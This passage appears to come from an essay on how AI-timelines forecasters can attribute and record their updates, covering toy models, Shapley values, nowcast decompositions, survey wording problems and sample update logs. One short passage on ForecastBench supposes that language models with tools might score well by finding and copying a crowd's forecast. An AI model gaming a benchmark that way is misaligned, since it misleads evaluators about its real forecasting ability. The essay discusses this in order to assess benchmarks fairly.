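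The test is also much harder to apply to a person than to a model, because a person can't choose to forget what she has heard. If Kokotajlo tried to say what he would have forecast in April 2026 without the company researchers, he would have to guess. They may also have influenced parts of his forecast where he didn't list them as a reason. If their confidence made him choose a doubling time of 4 months for METR's time horizon rather than 4.5, removing them from his list of reasons would not undo their effect on that number.

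### Changing one input at a time

Changing an input shows how sensitive a forecast is to it, but not whether it contributed to a particular revision. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Changing this parameter could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. But if the forecasters don't change it from one update to the next, it explains none of the difference between the two forecasts.

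Kokotajlo's two parameter changes of April 2026, to the doubling time (from 5.5 months to 4) and the required time horizon (from three years to one), did contribute, and a toy model shows how to divide the credit. Suppose AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the requirement:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

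With 2,000 hours in a work-year, three years is 6,000 hours, or 12.55 doublings from one hour. One year is 2,000 hours, or 10.97 doublings. This gives four possible waiting times, in months:

| | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 5.5 months | 69.03 | 60.31 |
| Doubling time of 4 months | 50.20 | 43.86 |

The two changes together bring AC forward by 25.2 months. If we change the doubling time first, it accounts for 18.8 months and the requirement for 6.3. If we change the requirement first, it accounts for 8.7 months and the doubling time for 16.4. Each pair sums to 25.1 rather than 25.2 because of rounding.

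The order matters because the shorter doubling time saves 1.5 months on every doubling, and the lower requirement removes 1.58 doublings. The two changes overlap by 1.58 × 1.5, or 2.4 months, and there is no reason to attribute that overlap to one change rather than the other. If we measure each change separately from the old forecast, we count the overlap twice and get a total of 27.5 months. If we remove each change separately from the new forecast, we leave the overlap out and get 22.8 months.

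Kokotajlo's published median moved by only about a year and a half. Unlike the toy model, the real one lets the growth of time horizons speed up, lets AI accelerate research, and takes its median from many runs with different parameters. The AI Futures Project did not publish how much of the change came from each input.

Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, even though he cut his doubling time by less, from 5.5 months to 4.5, and the group didn't report any change to his requirement. If doubling times are constant, the remaining wait shrinks by the same percentage as the doubling time. The cuts would then shorten Lifland's wait of about six years by 18% and Kokotajlo's wait of nearly four years by 27%, which is about a year for each. That leaves roughly half a year of each shift unexplained. Kokotajlo's lower requirement could explain his, but Lifland's must come from something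 else, such as the newly added models or the company researchers. This comparison is only suggestive, because neither forecaster uses constant doubling times.

The doubling time itself depends on several inputs. The group gave three reasons for shortening it: METR had revised its method and found a faster trend, new models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024, and the group had analysed the existing data further. A full attribution would also have to split the doubling time's share among these three reasons.

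### Averaging over all orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. Forecasters can use it on their inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the forecast over all the orders in which the inputs could be introduced. In the toy model, the doubling time's Shapley value is the average of 18.8 and 16.4, or 17.6 months, and the requirement's is 7.5 months.

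Shapley values always add up to the whole revision, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. The number of model runs needed doubles with each changed input, from four runs for two inputs (the four cells of the table) to 1,024 for ten. A forecaster who changed all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model would need more than 8 billion runs, so in practice she would try a random sample of the orders in which the inputs can be changed.

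In the example with overlapping evidence, the insiders and METR each get 20 points if they come first and 5 if they come second. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 12.5 points, and the two values add up to the 25 points she gained.

Averaging across possible orders of the evidence gives equal weight to orders that never occurred, and people who heard the same evidence in different orders may remember its influence differently. Lifland wrote that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and gave METR's estimate as the reason. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *Quickly, There's No Time* and regards many such updates as overdue. Mowshowitz had already counted the companies' own statements, so METR's report changed his forecast less, and both men could be describing their own updates accurately.

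A history of one forecast should take the evidence in the order it arrived. A forecaster who wants to know whether she could do without a source next time should test the forecast with that source removed. Shapley values suit a reader who wants to compare the importance of several sources and has no reason to favour whichever came first.

An input's measured contribution also depends on the scale. A forecaster who starts at 10% and receives two independent pieces of evidence, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 10, ends at 82%. The weaker piece adds 21 percentage points if it comes first and 29 if it comes second. In log odds, it adds the same amount in either order, because multiplying odds means adding their logarithms. The toy model multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings, so using logarithms makes the contributions independent of order there too. On that scale, the doubling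 time accounts for 70% of the change, or 17.7 months, almost exactly its Shapley value.

METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration has the same ambiguity. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of 1.8. If AI accounts for 80% of the change in the logarithm of speed, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is slightly closer to the logarithmic result, but "about twice" is too approximate to rule out either reading.

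### Dividing a revision into surprises

Economists have a similar problem with nowcasts, which are estimates of the current quarter's economic growth made before the official figure is out. New data arrive almost daily, and users want to know why the estimate has changed. Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno derived a formula that divides each revision among the new data:

revision = sum of [weight × (actual value − expected value)]

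The model supplies both the weights and the expected values. If the model's expected rise in factory output is 0.3%, the actual rise is 0.1%, and the weight is 0.5, the factory output release lowers the growth estimate by 0.1 percentage points. A release that matches its expected value doesn't change the estimate, however important the statistic is.

A forecaster of AC could do the same by writing down her expectations in advance. In the invented example below, she has also judged how far each surprise should move her date.

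| New information | Expected | Actual | Weight | Change in AC date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR doubling time | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 8 months later per extra month | 8 months earlier |
| Coding speedup in a company survey | 3x | 4x | 3 months earlier per extra 1x | 3 months earlier |
| Median date of ten company researchers | 2028 | 2028 | 4 months later per extra year | none |

The researchers have substantial weight here but caused none of the revision, because they said what she expected. New AI models that forecasters already expected don't move a forecast either. When a reader asked in August whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the AI Futures Project's forecasts, one of the forecasters thought it hadn't, since they already expected increasingly powerful models every few months.

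If two releases come out together, the formula calculates their weights jointly, so information they share isn't counted twice. If they come out a week apart, the forecaster compares the second with an expectation that the first has already changed. The order then matters again, because the first release gets the credit for what the two share.

The AI Futures Project could measure the November surprise because its model-based forecasts from August had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz asks what other people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He would have an answer if they had written down their expectations beforehand.

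The formula only works while the model stays the same, so forecasters who change the model need a separate entry for that change. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model, "in significant part" because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. "In significant part" could mean anything from about a third of the change to nearly all of it, but the explanation does identify which assumption to check. The November surprise concerned the same assumption, as AI appeared to be speeding up research far more than the model had allowed for.

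The August update combined changes to the data, the parameters and the model. The AI Futures Project added two methods of estimating when AC will arrive, and corrected an approximation that ignored how much AI was already speeding up progress and so put AC too early. The group described its timelines as slightly shorter overall, but a small net change can result from larger changes in opposite directions. Readers would need to know the size of each change to tell whether the new evidence had mattered much.

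### Regressing past forecasts on their inputs

Someone who has no model to rerun, and only a series of old forecasts, can look for a pattern in them. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the forecasts from the information available at the time:

forecast date = constant + a × METR's doubling time + b × company researchers' median date + error

If b is 0.3, the forecaster has tended to move her date by 0.3 years for each year the researchers moved theirs, when METR's doubling time stayed the same. Estimating b doesn't require her to remember or explain her revisions.

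The method needs far more forecasts than most people publish. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts a few times a year. The equation above has three adjustable numbers (the constant, a and b), so it will normally fit three forecasts perfectly, even if the inputs have nothing to do with them. By the time the group had published 40 forecasts, its forecasters would probably have changed their weights several times, or AC would have arrived.

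The inputs are also correlated, with company researchers tending to expect AC sooner when METR's doubling time gets shorter. At a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty in each weight is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the two inputs were uncorrelated. The regression may then predict the forecasts very well without showing whether METR or the researchers moved them.

Even a precise weight wouldn't prove that the researchers influenced the forecaster. If both try a new model and are impressed, their dates will move together even though neither has listened to the other. Kokotajlo could also influence company researchers, since they may read his forecasts.

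Psychologists who study expert judgment avoid most of these problems by inventing the cases. An experimenter could give Kokotajlo 40 descriptions of the state of AI and ask him for an AC date for each. In some, METR's doubling time would be short and the researchers sceptical, and in others the reverse. Because the experimenter varies the inputs independently, a regression can separate their effects. The exercise might take an afternoon, but it would measure how he responds to written descriptions, and a line about "respected researchers" might affect him less than a conversation with people he knows.

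### A documented case of deference

Kokotajlo says he chose his five-month doubling time for coding uplift minus one by "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, instead of using the shorter figure from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

In the survey, employees reported a speedup of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4x with Mythos Preview, about seven months later. The speedup minus one therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's long-term trend would have predicted, so Lifland and colleagues treated it as though it had come out when the trend would have reached its level. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

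They thought that employees probably overestimate their speedup, but pointed out that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias had been growing. If staff always report twice the true gain, for example, the true gain doubles just as often as the reported one. The two surveys also aren't fully comparable, because the 1.25x is a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean. That difference might explain some of the apparent growth, which would be a reason to choose a longer doubling time even without deferring to anyone.

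In the simple model, each doubling takes an extra month and a half, so the 4.25 doublings from 2x to Kokotajlo's AC threshold of 20x take about 6.4 months longer.

The effect on Kokotajlo's published forecast was probably smaller, because the doubling time enters only one of his three methods. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the model's website as giving that method 49.9% of the weight in his forecast and a median AC date of October 2027. That is about 14 months after the post, compared with 21 months in the simple model. If the delay shrinks in proportion, it is about 4.3 months for this method. The other methods gave similar dates, so about half of that delay, or two months, would carry over to his overall median of November 2027. Anyone with the model could replace this estimate by running the model with a doubling time of 3.5 months.

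If deference to Lifland and Greenblatt explains the whole gap, we can calculate his weight of advice for any doubling time they might have had in mind. If they had six months in mind, he moved 1.5 months out of a possible 2.5, a weight of 0.60. The weight also depends on whether we measure growth in months per doubling or in doublings per year.

| Lifland and Greenblatt's doubling time | Weight, using months per doubling | Weight, using doublings per year |
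|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 8 months | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 months | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The August post's text doesn't give Lifland's doubling time, which belongs in a linked comparison of the three authors' parameters. His AC median of January 2030, about 40 months after the post, allows a rough check. If he agreed with Kokotajlo about the 2x and the 20x, the simple model would need a doubling time of about 9.5 months to produce that date, which would make Kokotajlo's weight 0.25. But Lifland had added time for unknown errors and for shortages of training data, so his doubling time may have been well below 9.5 months. He may also have disagreed about the 2x and the 20x.

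Even with Lifland's exact figure, we couldn't calculate the weight, because Kokotajlo was also deferring to Greenblatt, and the post gives neither Greenblatt's doubling time nor the one Kokotajlo would have chosen alone. If he would have chosen four months because he distrusted the surveys, deference added only one month per doubling and delayed AC by 4.2 months in the simple model instead of 6.4.

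His estimate of the current coding speedup, 2x, is harder still to trace. He combined several sources, including a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x and probably understated the speedup, the 4x from Anthropic's survey, and a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. With his other two parameters unchanged, the simple model gives very different dates depending on which of these he uses:

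| Current coding speedup | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.2x (top of METR's range) | May 2029 |
| 1.7x (Greenblatt) | August 2028 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic's survey) | September 2027 |

Greenblatt's figure probably understates the speedup for coding alone, as the post notes. Kokotajlo's choice of 2x is close to Greenblatt's figure and far from the survey's, but this doesn't prove that Greenblatt influenced him most. A forecaster who had never heard of Greenblatt could have reached 2x by averaging METR's low figure with Anthropic's high one.

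### Do people know their own weights?

Forecasters may not be able to report accurately how much each input influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are often bad at this. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row, all of them identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

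Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often give the plausible reasons an onlooker would give, rather than recalling what happened in their minds. Critics replied that the researchers expected too much of subjects in some of the experiments. For example, a shopper who sees one row of stockings once can't detect the effect of position, which shows up only when an experimenter compares many shoppers. A forecaster who has just changed a parameter because of a colleague's remark is much better placed to know the reason.

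Studies of expert judgment allow a more direct comparison. Researchers ask people how much weight they give each piece of information, then use regression on their actual judgments to estimate the weights they really use. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of this work found that people tend to overstate their reliance on minor inputs and understate their reliance on the two or three that explain most of their judgments. In a small study of stockbrokers by Slovic and colleagues, the more experienced brokers described their own weights less accurately.

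Reilly and Doherty later showed people their own statistical weights mixed in with other people's, and many could recognise their own. People may therefore know more about their judgments than they can put into numbers. Statistical weights are also an imperfect standard, because when the inputs overlap, different sets of weights can predict the same judgments almost equally well.

These findings suggest two opposite corrections to the AI Futures Project's April statement that it didn't put much weight on the company researchers. If forecasters overstate minor inputs, the researchers may have mattered even less than the group thought. If forecasters miss influences that don't seem like good reasons, as the shoppers did, regular conversations with confident people may have mattered more. We can't tell from the post which is right. Kokotajlo's account of his five-month doubling time is easier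 to believe because he described a specific change to a specific number and named the people responsible. But he said "partly", so we don't know how much of the change was due to them.

A forecaster could use the invented cases to test her self-knowledge. She would first state how far a one-year change in the researchers' median should move her AC date, then give dates for 40 cases and compare her stated weight with the weight fitted to those dates. If the two differed a lot, she would have a reason to trust neither until she understood why.

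### Forecasting systems that can be rerun

AI forecasting systems make it much easier to remove an input. Someone can ask the same language model the same question twice, once with a crowd's forecast in the prompt and once without, and the first run doesn't affect the second.

This matters for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of how well language models forecast real events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a crowd has already given a probability. A model that receives this probability can score well just by repeating it. A reader of the institute's announcement of an update noticed that, with tool use, nearly every leading model from six months earlier beat the general public's median forecast. Better reasoning and research could explain that result, but so could models using tools to find the crowd's forecast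 and copy it. The reader was still hoping to see results for GPT-5, so the comparison is too old to show how today's models would do.

Another reader objected to the institute's comparison of a single model's forecast with the median forecast of many superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast, so the reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. Giving a model the crowd's forecast creates a similar mismatch, because the model's forecast then draws on many people's judgments.

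A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In an invented example, a model scores 0.16 by itself and 0.11 when given the crowd's forecast, while the crowd scores 0.10. The crowd's forecast improved the model's score by 0.05, but anyone who has that forecast would do better to use it and ignore the model. If the model had instead scored 0.08 with the crowd's forecast, the model would have added something the crowd lacked.

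The individual answers show how much the model defers. If its forecast is 40% without the crowd's forecast and 67% after seeing a crowd at 70%, it has moved 27 of the 30 points toward the crowd, a weight of advice of 0.9. The average weight over many questions measures the influence that Kokotajlo could only describe as "partly". It still misses any influence from the model's training data, which may include articles and forum posts by the same forecasters and would affect the forecast even without the crowd's number in the prompt.

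## Recording an update so that others can check it

A forecaster can't rerun her past judgments, so she has to record them when she makes them. A good update log lets a stranger repeat her calculation and dispute one step without rejecting the rest.

### A complete entry

Suppose a forecaster meets a researcher from an AI company at a workshop in March 2026. The researcher tells her he'd be surprised if his company still needed human software engineers at the end of 2029. Her log entry might look like this.

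| Field | Her entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question and conditions | AC at the leading AI company by 31 December 2029, assuming no government slowdown. Two named colleagues decide if it's unclear | Whether it came true, and whether another forecast concerns the same event |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | What evidence was available |
| Forecast before and after | 30%, then 36% (full distribution below) | The size of the change and, later, its accuracy |
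| Independent impression | 25% before and after | How much she relies on other people's beliefs |
| Source, words and date | Researcher on coding agents, in person, 2 March: "I'd be surprised if we still needed human engineers by the end of 2029" | Whether he said it, and whether he later changes his mind |
| Probability read into the words | 80%, but could be 65–90% | Whether others would read them the same way |
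| His own sources | Unreleased models, METR's chart, two colleagues already in this log | What she may be counting twice |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.7, reduced to 1.3 for overlap. His neutral answer is 70% | The arithmetic |
| What would reverse it | Back to 30% if the unreleased models turn out to have played no part in his view | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

The likelihood ratio comes from her view that he is an optimist who would have said 70% without new evidence. Odds of 4 (80%) divided by odds of 2.33 (70%) give 1.7. She thinks half of his evidence, measured in log odds, is already in her forecast, so she takes the square root, which is 1.3. That raises her odds from 0.43 (30%) to 0.56 (36%). She then scales up her probabilities for all periods to the end of 2029 by a common factor and scales down the rest.

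| AC arrives in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 6% | 7% |
| 2028 | 10% | 12% |
| 2029 | 14% | 17% |
| 2030–2032 | 25% | 23% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 23% |
| Later or never | 20% | 18% |

If she spreads the 2030–2032 probability evenly over the three years, her median moves about seven months earlier. Her independent impression stays at 25% because he gave her no reasons she could assess.

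Here is a vague version of the same update: "March 2026. Talked to someone at a lab who was very bullish. Shortened my timelines a bit." It is just as honest and much quicker to write, but a reader can't tell which milestone moved, how far, or whether the person at the lab was one of the people she had listened to in January.

The vague version also hides the weakest step, which is how she turned "I'd be surprised" into a probability. If the phrase meant 65%, the researcher was less confident than his usual 70%, and the same calculation lowers her forecast to 28%. If it meant 90%, her forecast rises to 46%. Her update depends almost entirely on how she read the phrase, and a reader who has the full entry and knows the researcher can correct her.

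The field for his own sources becomes more useful as the log grows. If one of his two colleagues repeats the prediction to her in June, she can see from that field that she has already counted it. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence describe a similar risk of double counting in companies, where a sales forecast passes through several departments and more than one may adjust it for the same reason.

### Copying out the exact question

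Writing down the question helps others see what a forecast is meant to estimate. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found a national retailer where this wasn't clear. Its staff's upward adjustments to statistical sales forecasts had increased the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550. They called the result a "forecast" too, and other managers could easily have mistaken it for the most likely level of sales.

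The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, had a similar problem in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each as the best match in December 2030. But its report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the "rapid" scenario would best match AI progress by 2030.

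A forecast of the percentage of panelists who will choose a scenario is not a probability. An EA Forum user pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that a respondent who expects 30% of panelists to choose a scenario should answer 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that figure.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is:

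0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

With the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would mean she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes her best answer 36%. Under absolute error it would be 20%, because she thinks 20% is by far the most likely share.

The institute corrected its wording. It had asked about panelists because their choices in 2030 can be counted, while people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. It also thought the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which rested on other questions too. That may well be right, but the answers to this question are hard to use. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if it asked for his own probability,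 and nobody knows how many others did the same. LEAP could have avoided the problem by asking for both numbers. A forecaster who quotes the 23% in her log should copy the question word for word beside it.

LEAP's next estimate of AGI timelines needs the same care. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050. The main text defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote defines it as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, with no limit on cost. A forecaster who logs only "experts say 2050" omits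 the condition, the panel vote and the fact that the paper's two definitions differ.

The same survey shows why the date matters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, experts estimated how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest measured at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. An answer of 3.4 hours given on 25 April implied that the longest measured time would more than double, but the same answer given on 9 May implied hardly any further progress.

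Questions can also change after people have answered them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists AI systems' probabilities and reasoning alongside probabilities from experts and the forecasting site Metaculus. It dates its copy of the Metaculus figures and marks questions that changed after the forecasts were made. A forecaster who links to an online question should therefore save a copy of it.

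### What happens when people have to give a reason

Writing a reason before changing a forecast may improve the forecast. Goodwin (2000) ran an experiment with people who could adjust statistical forecasts to allow for special events they knew were coming. Earlier research had found that people in this position change reliable forecasts needlessly and ignore others that would have been a good starting point. Goodwin tested three remedies: keeping the statistical forecast unless the person explicitly asked to change it, requiring a written reason for any change, and asking for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. The first two led people to use the statistical forecasts better and improved accuracy. The third was less successful.

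People who had to give a reason were less likely to change a forecast unnecessarily, but no less likely to make helpful changes, according to a later summary in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011). Even having to answer "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes.

Their own experiment tested a stricter rule. Participants forecast monthly demand for a product over 41 months, nine of which had sales promotions, and for some participants the software blocked small adjustments. Those participants made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also made fewer useful ones, and some of their adjustments became too large, so their forecasts were less accurate. A forecaster who refused to change a forecast by less than five points might likewise start rounding small updates up to five.

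These experiments used products with a sales history and a usually sound statistical forecast, and AC has neither. The nearest equivalent is to treat the last published forecast as the default and write down the reason for changing it before choosing the new number. Goodwin's result makes this worth trying, though nobody can yet measure whether it makes forecasts of AC more accurate.

Forecasters can also easily mistakenly believe that they already do this. Fildes and Goodwin describe a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies that the researchers themselves observed collected this information effectively.

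### Delphi panels, intelligence reports and the Bank of England

Other fields have procedures that record people's reasons. In a Delphi panel, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting. A coordinator then sends them a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons people gave for unusual ones, and they answer again. The experts don't know who gave which reason, so a person's reputation can't make a weak argument more persuasive. The coordinator's files contain each expert's estimates before and after, and the reasons they saw in between, which together make up much of an update log.

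Delphi hides the identity of the source, which helps people judge an argument they can assess for themselves. When they can't assess it, as with the researcher at the workshop, they need to know more about the source. American intelligence analysts work under rules designed for that situation. Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires the reports it covers to include sourcing information. This takes the form of a combination of citations, descriptions of individual sources and summary statements about the sourcing as a whole. Under ODNI's companion directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, the descriptions should cover whatever affects a source's quality and credibility.

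Under the directive, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists. The 2007 version, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, applied to the significant information on which a report's judgments depend. A forecaster could use the same limit and log only the articles about AI without which her number would have been different.

Federal News Network reported that, since December 2024, a further standard has governed how agencies cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. Forecasters need such a standard too. If a forecaster reads in a chatbot's answer that experts now expect AC in 2028, she should log the system, the date and the prompt, and then find out which experts the answer refers to.

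A log is most useful when someone later investigates an error. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024, after the Bank had badly underestimated inflation. He recommended that its staff regularly highlight large forecast errors and their sources, especially errors that didn't come from surprises in standard inputs such as energy prices. If the Bank assumed the wrong energy price, its model may still be sound, but if it had the right price and still got inflation wrong, something in the model or the staff's judgment needs fixing. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to know which inputs the forecasters assumed.

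### How AI forecasters explain their updates

Ajeya Cotra had to make this distinction from memory. In December 2024 she predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, she first suspected that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue instead of December's multiplied by 12. She then decided that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion by the growth she expected. A friend had since told her that the true starting figure was closer to $6.4 billion.

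If that is right, the input caused about half of the miss. Her prediction implied growth by a factor of 3.8, which would have taken $6.4 billion to about $24 billion. The remaining $6 billion or so of the miss came from underestimating growth. If she had logged one line, "$4.5 billion × 3.8", she would not have had to work out afterwards where the error came from. She also felt that she had made the opposite mistake in earlier years, expecting too much of AI's real-world usefulness, but she couldn't check because she hadn't registered clear predictions.

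Her forecasts for 2026 are much easier to audit. She forecast the length of the longest task that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was about five hours. She later explained that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up.

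Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Because she had published percentiles, readers can see her new guess was far outside the range she had thought likely. She was cautious about the new measurement, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

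Cotra's record of another forecast is less complete. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters, including people she regards as more bullish than herself, told her this seemed a bit high. After the Opus 4.6 result she wrote that 10% felt "in the right ballpark again". The word "again" suggests that their comments had lowered her estimate for a while, but she gave no figure for that period. A reader who compared the two posts would see 10% both times and conclude that her estimate had not changed, though it may have fallen and then risen.

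Her definition of full automation also shifted slightly. In January, it meant the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In the later post, it meant AI did all the work with no humans necessary. The later wording is probably shorthand, but taken literally it is a stricter test.

Ryan Greenblatt's account of his update in early 2026 comes closer to a full entry. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) (SWE is software engineering), he moved his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. He listed four main causes:

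- Several new models had exceeded his expectations, and then their successors did so again.
- AI had completed very large software projects whose results were easy to check, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.
- He now expected companies to increase the computing power used for training substantially in 2026.
- He had found that better scaffolding, the software that organises an AI's work on a long task, made more difference than he had thought.

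He also recorded that he had underestimated how long a task AI could manage if it was easy to check and needed few new ideas. He had expected such tasks to be about four times as long as those AI could manage on METR's test suite, and now thought the factor was about 20. He listed evidence from the same period against shorter timelines too, above all that AI still had poor judgment in many areas and was improving more slowly there.

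Greenblatt gave no weight for any of the four causes, so readers can only work out their combined effect. In a footnote, he put the probability of full automation at perhaps 26%. Moving from his earlier 15% to 26% doubles the odds, so the net likelihood ratio of everything he had learned was about 2. He also gave 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than go back to using the AI of 2020. Comparing the earlier 15% with this 30% would give a ratio of 2.4 and overstate his update. Readers can avoid this error because Greenblatt warned them that the definitions differed.

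LEAP collects reasons on a much larger scale. Its panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys. These explanations are useful partly because people can make the same forecast for different reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panelists attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others argued that better AI agents would let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring. A fall in AI share prices would fit the first view and should make people who hold the second less confident in it.

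The institute's June 2026 results show how far panelists had moved but not why; the announcement refers readers to a separate analysis of the written reasons. The panel had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, but 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so no single piece of news can explain the result.

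A panelist's reasons for a forecast also may not explain why she changed it. She might write in both surveys that AI will transform science, but have raised her rating because of a new model she never mentions. LEAP could learn the reasons for a change by showing returning panelists their old answers and asking what had changed since.

### Objections to keeping a log

The sample entry might take a quarter of an hour to write, which is too long for every conversation about AI but short enough for a group that publishes a few forecasts a year. Unrecorded adjustments take time as well. Goodwin and colleagues cite a pharmaceutical company whose managers spent 80 person-hours a month in meetings to review and adjust forecasts, and improved only 51% of them. For small changes, a forecaster can write one line with the date, the source and the number of points. She shouldn't leave them out, because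 ten changes of two points can add up to 20.

A likelihood ratio of 1.3 may also look more precise than anyone's judgment of a workshop remark could be. Greenblatt raised this concern about his own figures, which he said were likely to change a good deal on further reflection. He still expected to forecast a little worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. A shaky estimate of 26% may still be closer to the right figure than 30%. A forecaster can also record the imprecision in the log. The range of 65–90% in the sample entry corresponds to a final forecast anywhere from 28% to 46%, whereas "a bit" doesn't show how unsure the forecaster was.

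More seriously, people may invent their reasons. Fildes and Goodwin describe how, in December 2003, the price of US government bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein and fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News attributed both movements to his capture. Forecasters can also invent reasons, and they can't observe everything that influences them. Writing the entry before the outcome is known helps, because the forecaster can't fit her reason to the result. Forecasters who write nothing down may also later forget their reasons.

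The field for what would reverse the change is a better test. The forecaster in the example wrote that she would go back to 30% if the unreleased models had played no part in the researcher's view. If she learns this and stays at 36%, then either she has new evidence, which should have its own entry, or the models weren't why she changed her forecast. Her reason can also help without being perfectly accurate. In Goodwin's experiment, just requiring a reason prevented many needless changes.

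Confidential conversations are the hardest case. An AI company could punish a researcher for what he said in private, and if forecasters published every remark, researchers would stop talking to them. Intelligence agencies constantly face this problem, and ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) tells them to write versions of their reports at the lowest level of secrecy that still protects sources and methods, so that more people can read them.

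A forecaster can do something similar by anonymising an entry. If she describes her source as "a researcher on coding agents at a leading AI company, who has seen unreleased models and is usually optimistic", readers have most of what they need to judge the likelihood ratio. She can also paraphrase the source's words and give the month instead of the day. Greenblatt did a version of this when he told readers that his test projects and some cybersecurity results had influenced him but withheld the details.

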